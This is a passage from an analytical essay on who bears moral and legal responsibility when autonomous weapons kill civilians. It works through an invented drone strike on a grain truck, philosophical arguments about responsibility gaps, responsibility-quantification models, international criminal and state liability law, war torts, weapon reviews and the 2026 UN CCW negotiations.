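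That reply blurs the difference between predicting a particular error and predicting that there will be errors. Matthias accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he holds that statistics about a machine's performance don't help settle who is responsible, because they can't guarantee that it will make no mistakes. That doesn't seem to follow. Someone who fires a rifle into the air over a town can't predict whom the bullet will hit, but we blame him because he knew it might hit somebody.

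The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar thought to weapons and draws a stronger conclusion.

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can rightly answer for the people it kills, especially civilians.
2. The more a weapon acts for reasons of its own, the less its programmers, or the officer who sent it, can rightly answer for what it does.
3. The weapon can't answer for it either, since punishing a machine would be meaningless.
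4. So nobody can rightly answer for the deaths that a fully autonomous weapon causes.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason is that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying who was responsible.

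In Sparrow's test case, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error, had clear orders and understood the situation. It had reasons for the attack, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. The grain truck case is very different because no person or machine in the valley decided to kill a civilian.

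Sparrow also accepts that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some accidents in war. He objects to weapons for which this is typical. His argument would therefore count against the drone only if nobody could fairly be held responsible for most of its wrongful killings. That is possible, but it would need evidence.

### Many hands

Blame can be hard to assign even when no machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the results. One traditional solution is to blame whoever is at the top, and another is to blame the whole group. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what he or she had contributed and known. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes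 that responsibility also becomes harder to ascribe as technology grows more complex.

One way to tell Thompson's problem from Matthias's is to imagine that everyone who worked on the weapon had met before the accident and shared what they knew. If they could then have foreseen the harm, the problem is Thompson's, because the knowledge existed but was divided among many people. If they still could not have foreseen it, the problem is Matthias's, because the machine was unpredictable.

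If the people behind the drone had met, they would probably have found the problems in an afternoon. The recogniser's makers would have brought their error rates and the army its estimate of the valley's traffic, and anyone could have calculated from these that two in three flagged trucks would be civilian. The commander would have mentioned that the drone flies home when the link drops, and the lost-link designers would have corrected her. The same is true of the Black Hawks over Iraq, where no program chose a target. If the fighter pilots and the helicopter crews had talked through their rules that morning, they would have discovered that they were following different ones.

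A meeting would not have helped if the recogniser had mistaken an odd pattern of shadows for a truck, because nobody there would have known about that pattern. Interaction accidents that involve learning machines can therefore also raise Matthias's problem, but most interaction accidents mainly raise Thompson's.

An army can make somebody responsible for collecting scattered knowledge, and if it appoints nobody, that omission may itself deserve blame. After the Gettysburg shootdown, Vice Admiral Wikoff accepted that adding up the risks had been his job. But the job gets harder as systems grow. Somebody should compare the assumptions of each pair of parts, and a conscientious person could miss one, since a weapon with 20 parts has 190 pairs and one with 100 parts has 4,950.

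### Answering for a risk

A commander who releases an autonomous weapon knows that it will sometimes choose wrongly, even if she can't predict when. One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that she is responsible for taking that risk, and deserves blame if it was not worth taking. Marcus Schulzke makes a similar reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. He argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility, and that the people who must answer for a weapon's actions can be found there.

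The reply works well against the argument from unpredictability, but it covers only risks the commander had reason to see. If she had known how misleading the score of 0.98 was in the valley and sent the drone anyway, she would have been reckless. She didn't know, so the people who let that number reach her deserve more blame than she does.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything that happens in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for a weapon's actions in advance.

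One clear advantage of this arrangement is that a general who will have to answer for every mistake is likely to ask hard questions before signing. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make the general deserve it, just as volunteering to serve a thief's sentence doesn't make an innocent man a thief. The arrangement also tempts everyone below the general to stop worrying about mistakes, since someone else has agreed to take the blame for them.

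Soldiers sometimes accept responsibility for outcomes they could not have foreseen. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

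The philosopher Bernard Williams called the feeling behind this "agent-regret". A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels something that a bystander doesn't, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Ramos argues from his experience that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat. His story is good evidence that a person can take responsibility in a way that a drone can't, but weaker evidence that human decisions are safer, since everything he relied on pointed to the same wrong conclusion. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

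### Sharing responsibility

If no single person knew enough, perhaps designers, buyers and users share the responsibility. Jayanti and Avin (2024) explored this in *It Takes a Village* with a mock British parliamentary inquiry. In their scenario, a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. They interviewed 18 experts in fields such as military strategy, procurement, law, ethics and robotics, and asked what each would need to know to decide who was accountable.

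The British government held that its existing system was adequate, with checks throughout a weapon's life. Jayanti and Avin found that most discussion of human control nevertheless focused on the final decision to attack, while the experts pointed to human choices at every earlier stage. Officials decide what the weapon is for. Designers choose what the operator's screen leaves out, testers choose the conditions for the trials, and buyers trade performance against cost. Later, commanders need to learn how a new setting differs from those where the weapon has worked.

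The list could make the problem of many hands worse by adding more people who might share responsibility. It helps only if each stage comes with a definite duty. Jayanti and Avin count documenting and communicating a system's known limitations among the design choices. If the recogniser's makers had had a clear duty to state what traffic they assumed when calculating their score, they would have breached it by saying nothing. Nobody would then have had to argue about whether a reasonable engineer would have thought to mention the assumption.

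Jayanti and Avin present these findings as preliminary and do not give a method for weighing one person's share of the blame against another's. A designer who hid a known limitation and a buyer who never asked about it may both have contributed to an accident, but the designer did something much worse.

### Harm that is nobody's fault

Even a careful search may find nobody at fault for some harms. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to travel from Earth, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, so society bears the cost, as it often does through taxes and insurance.

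The example makes the loss look easier to accept than it would be in war. NASA's taxpayers lost their own vehicle. The family of a truck driver in the valley never agreed to share the risks of the army's drone programme and gets none of its benefits. The state that sent the drone should therefore pay, even if none of its officers deserves punishment. People often owe repair without being at fault, as when a careful guest breaks a vase. (Whether the law requires a state to pay is a separate matter.)

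Besides money, repair can include an honest explanation, an apology and a change to the weapon. The explanation would meet part of Sparrow's demand, because the relatives would learn why the driver died. It would not identify a person who decided that he should die, because in this case nobody made that decision.

Calling a harm faultless can also become a habit. An accident that may have been nobody's fault the first time is much harder to excuse when it happens again. After destroying the first grain truck, the army knows, or ought to know, that the score misleads people in places with little military traffic. If it pays the family, changes nothing and destroys a second truck, it can no longer claim that it didn't know.

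We also have to choose between having fewer deaths and having someone to blame for them. In the invented campaign described earlier, human operators made about 20 mistaken attacks and autonomous weapons about 9 on average. Even if every human mistake had a culprit and no machine mistake did, it would seem strange to prefer the 20. Sparrow could answer that an army that can't punish anyone will eventually grow careless and kill more people. That worry is serious for deliberate crimes, but punishing honest mistakes may do less good than finding and correcting the mismatch.

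### Blaming the nearest person, or the machine

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, as the case of the Patriot's tactical director illustrated. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the cockpit automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

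The person nearest the accident is easy to identify, acted last and usually had formal authority to stop the machine. Prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's test car but not the company, and the Navy's investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain harshly while admitting that earlier decisions had limited his options.

Elish's term is a useful warning, but the nearest person can still be partly to blame. Uber's operator, for example, was looking away from the road. Safety investigators sometimes use a "substitution test", asking whether another competent person with the same training and information would have done much the same. Other Patriot crews would quite likely have fired at the Tornado too, which suggests that most of the fault was not the crew's. The test is less useful when an entire force has become careless, because any substitute will be careless too.

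The opposite mistake is to excuse people by blaming the system. People had warned about Patriot's classifications before the 2003 shootdowns, and about the Aegis display before the one in 1988. Those who received such warnings and could have acted on them can't claim that the accident simply emerged from a complex system.

How much blame people deserve for not acting on a warning depends partly on how many false warnings they received. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) discuss the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether failing to follow a warning always justifies such consequences, since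 fraud detection systems raise many false alarms.

Suppose such a system raises 1,000 alarms a year and five are real. A clerk who dismisses one alarm after a quick check has probably done nothing wrong, even if it happens to be one of the five. The managers who knew about the many false alarms and left the clerk to deal with them have a weaker excuse.

### When every condition was necessary

Before blaming people, we usually want to know whether they caused the harm. The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" what they did. By this test, nearly everyone involved was a cause of the grain truck's destruction, since a change to any one of several decisions or beliefs would have saved it. The truck would also have survived if the ridge had been lower or the driver had stayed at home.

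The test is accurate, but we can't use it to pick out a culprit. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tend to single out something abnormal or a deliberate human act, and treat everything else as background. This explains why nobody blames the ridge. It is less helpful when every part behaved normally, because what counts as abnormal then depends on whose expectations we use. A drone attacking without a link would seem abnormal to the commander but normal to the designers.

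The "but for" test can also identify too few causes. If two legs of the Mars Polar Lander gave false signals, neither signal passes the test, because the other would have shut off the engines anyway.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that deals with this second difficulty. As Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain, it gives each participant a responsibility of

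1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that participant's action made the difference. For each of the two legs N is 1, because the other leg's signal would have to disappear first, so each gets a half. In the case of the grain truck, N is 0 for everybody who passes the "but for" test, and each gets the maximum score of 1. The measure therefore rescues causes that the ordinary test misses, but it doesn't divide responsibility among people whose actions were all necessary.

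### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer wanted a measure for designers, who must consider the average of many future decisions rather than a single past one. Their ResQu model measures how much of what a person and a machine do together comes from the person alone. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is sure to happen has an entropy of 0.

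Let Y be the machine's classification of a target and X the person's decision to attack or not. If the person always has the final word, her share is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

H(X) is the uncertainty about her decision, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's classification. The share is 1 if her decisions are unrelated to the machine's classifications and 0 if the classifications determine her decisions.

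Suppose a machine examines 100 trucks and labels half of them military. An officer attacks 45 of those 50, and also 5 of the 50 that the machine labelled civilian. She attacks half the trucks overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. Within each group she agrees with the machine nine times in ten, which leaves

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Her share is therefore 47%. The table gives the result for other rates of agreement, again with half the trucks labelled military.

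| How often she agrees with the machine | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies targets while a person decides whether to attack. They assumed that she is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and wants the same things as its designers. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20%, although she makes every final decision. If the time she needs is ignored, it also makes no difference in the model whether she must approve each attack or can only stop it. The calculation supports Douer and Meyer's conclusion that demands to keep a human "in the loop" can be misleading.

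*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the participants' actual shares of responsibility and with how responsible they felt. But participants who were poor at the task relied less than the ideal on a system that was much better at it, so they took on a larger share than was good for the results.

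In the table's last row, an officer who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets a share of zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision. No rational officer would behave like this, but the example shows a limit of the formula, which measures how unpredictable her decisions are given the machine's output rather than how much control she has. Her share would also be zero if she and the machine examined every truck independently and neither ever made a mistake, because they would always agree.

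The formula is even less suited to dividing blame. It considers only one person and one machine, so it counts the designers, testers and buyers as part of the machine. It also leaves out the decision to use the weapon. The formula gives a commander who releases a fully autonomous drone over a crowded market a share of zero in choosing its targets, but she would deserve a great deal of blame.

In their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer extend the model to single past events and add a separate measure of whether the person acted reasonably. In one example, 20% of the items that a person must judge are real signals, and a warning system classifies one item as a signal. The system's evidence alone makes the probability of a signal 72%. The person's own observation points so strongly the other way that the combined probability is only 8%. She gains 10 points for a correct decision, and loses 10 for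 accepting a false signal and 20 for rejecting a real one. Accepting is worth −8.4 points on average and rejecting is worth 7.6:

0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

She rejects the item, and it turns out to be real. By Douer and Meyer's measure, she contributed 79% of the information behind the decision, which makes her the main source of a harmful mistake. She deserves no blame for it because her decision was completely reasonable.

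The measure of reasonableness compares the exponential of the chosen option's value with that of the best option's, so it depends on the units used for the payoffs. In one of the paper's borderline cases, the slightly worse option scores 78%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would change nothing about the choice, but the score would fall below 10%. Setting the payoffs also requires answering the hardest moral question. To apply the method to the valley, somebody would first have to decide how many escaped military trucks are as bad as one dead civilian.

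## What does the law do when no one intended the harm?

Suppose the strike on the grain truck killed the driver and his son. Every program in the drone met its specification, and the commander broke no order. Suppose also that the commander's state has joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) and ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and that American companies built the drone. The family could hope for a criminal trial, a claim against the state or a lawsuit against the companies. All three could easily fail, for different reasons.

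### War crimes and the guilty mind

The ICC's Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly out of proportion to the military advantage.

The prosecutor has to prove what was in the accused's mind. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge, unless another rule sets a different standard. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". She knows a fact if she is aware of it.

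The commander meant to send the drone into the valley. She did not mean it to attack without her, since she believed it was on its way home, and she never saw the truck. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the mistake need not be a reasonable one. The engineers are even further from guilt. The lost-link designers knew the drone might attack unsupervised, but they expected it to attack military trucks. (A prosecutor would have more to work with in Zaporizhzhia, where the operators apparently chose a petrol station in a city.)

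Human decisions raise the same problem. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, Afghanistan. An informant had assured his staff that only insurgents were there. The bombs killed up to about 100 people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed he was attacking insurgents.

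The harder cases concern people who knew of a risk and took it anyway, and international judges have disagreed about them. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges accepted a similar standard in 2007, in an early ruling against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, but other ICC judges rejected it two years later. In 2014 the ICC's Appeals Chamber held that a person who did not mean to cause a consequence must have foreseen it as a "virtual certainty" to be guilty.

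This largely settles the meaning of Article 30, but some lawyers argue that the crime of attacking civilians should have a lower standard of its own. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin objects that commanders often launch lawful attacks knowing that some civilians may die. If awareness of that risk counted as intent, the law would not distinguish a commander who accepted limited and lawful civilian losses from one who set out to kill civilians. This is a strong objection to stretching the word "intentionally", but a weaker one to creating a separate crime of reckless attack, which states could do by treaty.

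"Virtual certainty" is also an awkward standard for a weapon that makes many choices. Suppose a commander knows that only 32% of the trucks flagged in the valley are military. If she permits one attack, the chance of hitting a civilian truck is 68%, which is nowhere near certainty. If she releases the drone to make five attacks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one civilian truck is

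1 − 0.32⁵ ≈ 99.7%.

She can then be virtually certain that somebody innocent will be hit without being certain about any particular truck. Article 30 does not settle whether the court should consider the mission as a whole, as a prosecutor would want, or each attack separately, as her lawyer would want.

A recklessness standard would not lead to a conviction for the strike on the first grain truck, because nobody knew how misleading the score was. It could lead to one for a later strike if an officer had read the inquiry's report and sent the drone back into service unchanged.

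National law can go further, because many military codes punish negligence. American prosecutors brought charges of this kind after the Black Hawk shootdown. But prosecutors would still need to identify someone who fell below the standard of a competent officer or engineer, and in an interaction accident each person may have fallen only slightly below it, or not at all.

### Command responsibility

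Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not commit. Under Article 28 of the ICC's Statute, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit those crimes, and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence and much easier to prove than intent, so the rule looks like a promising way to hold commanders responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons.

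Article 28 applies only if somebody else has committed a crime. It would apply if a soldier under her command had secretly set the drone to attack any truck, in order to starve the valley, and she had ignored the signs. In the invented strike no subordinate did anything criminal, and the drone cannot commit a crime because it has no intent. The engineers might have been careless, but they were not under her command.

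A court would struggle to treat the drone as a subordinate, even though commanders supervise both soldiers and machines, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The draft rules that the CCW's expert group (GGE on LAWS) circulated in December 2025 also weigh against the comparison. They record provisional agreement that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

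A legislature could instead make it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon without taking reasonable care to understand it. Courts would then not have to pretend that the drone is guilty. The offence might not apply to the commander, though, because she had trained on a model that did turn back and she had no particular reason to think this one was different.

### What the family must prove against the state

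A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It then owes reparation, which can include compensation.

Attributing the drone's use to a state is easy because soldiers act on behalf of their state even when they exceed their orders, and under Protocol I a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. Since soldiers sent the drone, no one needs to decide whether the drone itself "acted".

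Proving a breach is much harder, because IHL does not forbid every attack that kills civilians. The family would have to identify a rule and show that the state broke it.

| Rule in Protocol I | The family's case | The state's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never make civilians the object of an attack | The drone struck a civilian truck | The army meant to strike a military truck |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Two in three trucks that the drone flagged in the valley were civilian | In the trials, 98% of flagged trucks were military |
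| No attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Two people died for no military gain | The army expected no civilian deaths |
| Take all feasible precautions to verify the target | Nobody looked at the truck or checked the score against local traffic | Nobody had reason to doubt the score |

Lawyers disagree about the first row. On one view, the rule is about what the attacker was trying to hit, so an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't break it. On another, the state owes civilians protection from attack, and its soldiers' good faith matters only when a court considers punishing them. Many military lawyers take the first view, and Britain declared when it ratified Protocol I that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

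The precautions claim is probably the family's best. Headquarters could have estimated the traffic in the valley, and asking the contractor how it had calculated the score would have been feasible by any standard.

But the duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The recogniser's makers knew what the trials had looked like, but they didn't plan or decide upon the attack. The planners knew about the valley but not about the trials. International law has no settled rule for combining what different people in a state knew, let alone what its contractors knew. The outcome of a case about an interaction accident could therefore depend on how the court assesses what the state could have known. The state may have taken every precaution if the court considers only what each officer could see, but it clearly failed if the court considers what the state could have learned by comparing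 its own records with the contractor's.

Even a good claim may have no court that can hear it. States usually bring such claims against each other, and individuals have no settled right under IHL to sue for compensation. The family's own courts would probably have to dismiss the case, because states are generally immune from one another's courts. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed in 2012 that this immunity protected Germany in Italian courts even from claims over Nazi war crimes.

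Victims may fare no better in the attacking state's courts. Relatives of people killed near Kunduz sued in Germany, and in 2016 the country's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the ordinary law on officials' liability did not apply to military operations abroad. Germany had already paid $5,000 each to many of the families, without accepting a legal duty to do so. When the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the Iranian victims had a government willing to spend years pursuing their claim. Iran took the United States to the ICJ, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

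### When meeting the specification is a defence

The family might do better suing the companies, which have no sovereign immunity. In an ordinary American product case, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it built every unit exactly as designed. The rule is different for military equipment because of a Supreme Court case over a helicopter crash.

In 1983 a Marine helicopter went down off the coast of Virginia during training. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards and that water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if

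1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

The Court reasoned that the government has to be free to trade safety against military performance, and that contractors would charge the government more to cover the cost of lawsuits.

We have assumed that everything in the drone conformed to its specification, which gives the manufacturer an excellent defence even as it makes the accident puzzling for an investigator. The family could still challenge the first condition. The army approved the 95% and 2% error rates, but if it let the company decide how to calculate the score, a court might find that the army never approved that part of the design.

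The third condition protects a supplier that does not know about a danger. The recogniser's makers did not know that the planner would treat their score as a probability everywhere, so they had nothing to warn about. The Court included this condition because a manufacturer would otherwise have a reason to hide what it knew. It still gives a supplier little incentive to find out how another company will use its product, which the recogniser's makers did not know.

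The family would also face an obstacle that did not arise in Boyle's training accident. Relatives of the Vincennes victims sued the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the deaths had resulted from combat. It held that those who direct force at a perceived enemy in wartime owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they target, even if they have misidentified them. Under this reasoning, a court would probably dismiss the grain truck case before anyone examined the score.

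### War torts

A tort is a wrong for which someone owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. A factory owner, for example, may have to pay for poisoning a river even if nobody deserves prison. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that international law needs a similar category because an autonomous weapon can seriously violate IHL without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. In such cases, she argued, the state that used the weapon should be liable.

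This version would help the family only if they could prove a violation, so they would still have to argue about honest mistakes and feasible precautions. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof later proposed that states pay for civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the act was lawful. The family would then have to prove only that the drone killed their relatives. This proposal no longer depends on the weapon being autonomous.

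The broader version suits interaction accidents well because the family could be paid without anyone first establishing which of several assumptions was wrong. The state would also be the one to pay, and it is in the best position to find out whether the assumptions are compatible because it bought the parts, trained the commander and chose the valley.

Space law provides a partial precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a spacecraft is liable for any damage the spacecraft does on the ground, even if nobody was negligent. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid half. But falling satellites are rare, while armies at war expect to damage thousands of properties a year.

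Critics worry that states would treat compensation as a fee for killing people. Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside war crimes, so paying compensation would not protect a state's soldiers from prosecution. An army's financial incentive to prevent deaths would depend on the size of the payments. In the earlier estimate for the valley, making the drone turn back when its link dropped would spare two civilian trucks in every thousand vehicles. In Iraq in the mid-2000s, American condolence payments were normally limited to $2,500 for a death. At that rate, with one death per truck, the change would save the army $5,000 for every thousand vehicles. At $1 million a death, it would save $2 million. Low payments might therefore do little to make civilians safer.

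Fairness between the two sides is a harder problem. A country defending itself would have to pay for lawful harm its forces caused while driving out an invader. Fighters who hide among civilians could also increase the amount their enemy owes. A treaty could make the aggressor pay for the harm both sides did, but states rarely agree on who the aggressor is while they are negotiating peace.

A scheme that covers lawful accidents should probably cover those caused by people as well as those caused by autonomous weapons. Crootof started with autonomous weapons alone, which might seem easier. But if such a scheme included lawful mistakes, it could encourage armies to use people even when people make more mistakes. In the invented campaign described earlier, autonomous weapons would make about 9 mistakes on average and people about 20. An army that had to pay only for its machines' mistakes would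 pay for about 9 if it used autonomous weapons and for none if it used people.

The most serious obstacle is that states would have to consent. No treaty on war torts exists, and the states with the largest armed forces have the most to lose from one. Even with a treaty, a family would need to show whose drone it was, which would depend on the evidence and on whether anyone had a duty to investigate.

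### Do weapon reviews examine the whole system?

All of these routes begin after somebody has died, but Article 36 of Protocol I is meant to apply earlier. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified Protocol I, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Only a small minority of the treaty's more than 170 parties are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews.

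Article 36 does not limit the review to a single piece of hardware. A "method of warfare" includes the way forces use a weapon, and the ICRC's 2006 guide for reviewers advises against assessing a weapon separately from how its users intend to employ it. In practice, much depends on what the developers submit. A lawyer who received only the recogniser and its error rates would find nothing unlawful about it. A lawyer who received the whole drone and the results of the trials near the front would probably approve that too. To see the problem, a lawyer would have had to know about the valley and either do the arithmetic or ask somebody who could.

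Reviewers normally assess a weapon for the uses that the armed forces expect when they acquire it. This is reasonable for a rifle, which behaves much the same everywhere, but it works poorly for a learned component whose error rates mean different things in different places.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS made useful improvements. It described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, which suggests that reviewers should examine the combination as a whole. Under the draft, states should also review later modifications that significantly affect how the system finds and attacks targets, or its likely effects. A software update could therefore prompt a new review, but moving the drone to the valley would not, because the move doesn't modify the drone.

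The draft listed these measures under a heading on what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for the phrase to be deleted because it wanted the text negotiated into a binding instrument. Protocol I already requires its parties to review new weapons, so listing that duty among things they "should" do risks making it look optional.

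### What the expert group agreed

The CCW's group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to diplomats the following week. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described elements covering what counts as an autonomous weapon, how international humanitarian law applies, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability.

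Just before the report was adopted, the chair clarified the definition for the record. According to his account, published by the United Nations, a weapon meets the definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The invented drone would therefore fall within the definition even while the commander was approving its targets, because it could attack without her approval. A definition based on intended use might not have covered it. The chair also distinguished a particular formation that soldiers have identified from a category within which the system picks its own targets. "Military trucks in this valley" is a category, so this distinction would not exclude the drone either.

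The December draft stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Peru was among the states that supported keeping this principle, according to the United Nations. Under it, no army could answer the family by blaming the algorithm. But the draft keeps states and individuals responsible "for their decisions", in accordance with existing law. The commander would answer for sending the drone, the planners for choosing the valley and the designers for the lost-link logic. The principle therefore narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it, because nobody would clearly answer for how those decisions combined.

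The rule on effects is more useful to the family. The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Whether this covers the case depends on who must be able to anticipate the effects. The drone's makers and the army could have done so by pooling what they knew, but the people who sent the drone could not have done so alone. Another paragraph fits the case better. It recommends that "those responsible for their use" be able to anticipate and control the effects, and suggests limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

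Such limits cap the damage whatever the cause of the error, as Harpy's design does by allowing each munition only one attack.

The group kept changing its text until the last evening. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, summarises a Washington Post report that in the final 15 hours, American and Russian diplomats removed wording that would have required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that they also removed a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI. The newspaper relied partly on anonymous sources, but Austria complained publicly that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

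Losing the word "reliable" would have made little difference in the grain truck case, because each part of the drone was reliable. Requiring the drone to be "predictable" would have helped only if the requirement applied to the system in the place where the army used it. Human review is the greatest loss. The commander might have been misled by the score of 0.98, but requiring her to look at each target would at least have stopped the drone from attacking while the link was down.

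Even the strongest wording left in the report may create no new duties. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated that paragraphs containing "must", including those on anticipating effects and on legal reviews, only reflected duties each state already had. Türkiye is not a party to Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph on reviews would not bind it to Article 36.

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's Review Conference in November was to decide whether to start those negotiations.

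### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference ended in Geneva early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, the 128 member states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The states will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. They wanted countries to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

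The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that IHL already governs these weapons. At the September meeting, it had also said that the weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the last night. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol", then the presumption that the instrument would become one. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 the proposal was only for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States can now veto any move towards binding rules. They could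 already do so before that night, because the CCW required consensus.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, was more positive. Its foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The expert group's earlier task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and the states have now at least agreed to draft one, though this seems a small step after more than ten years of discussion.

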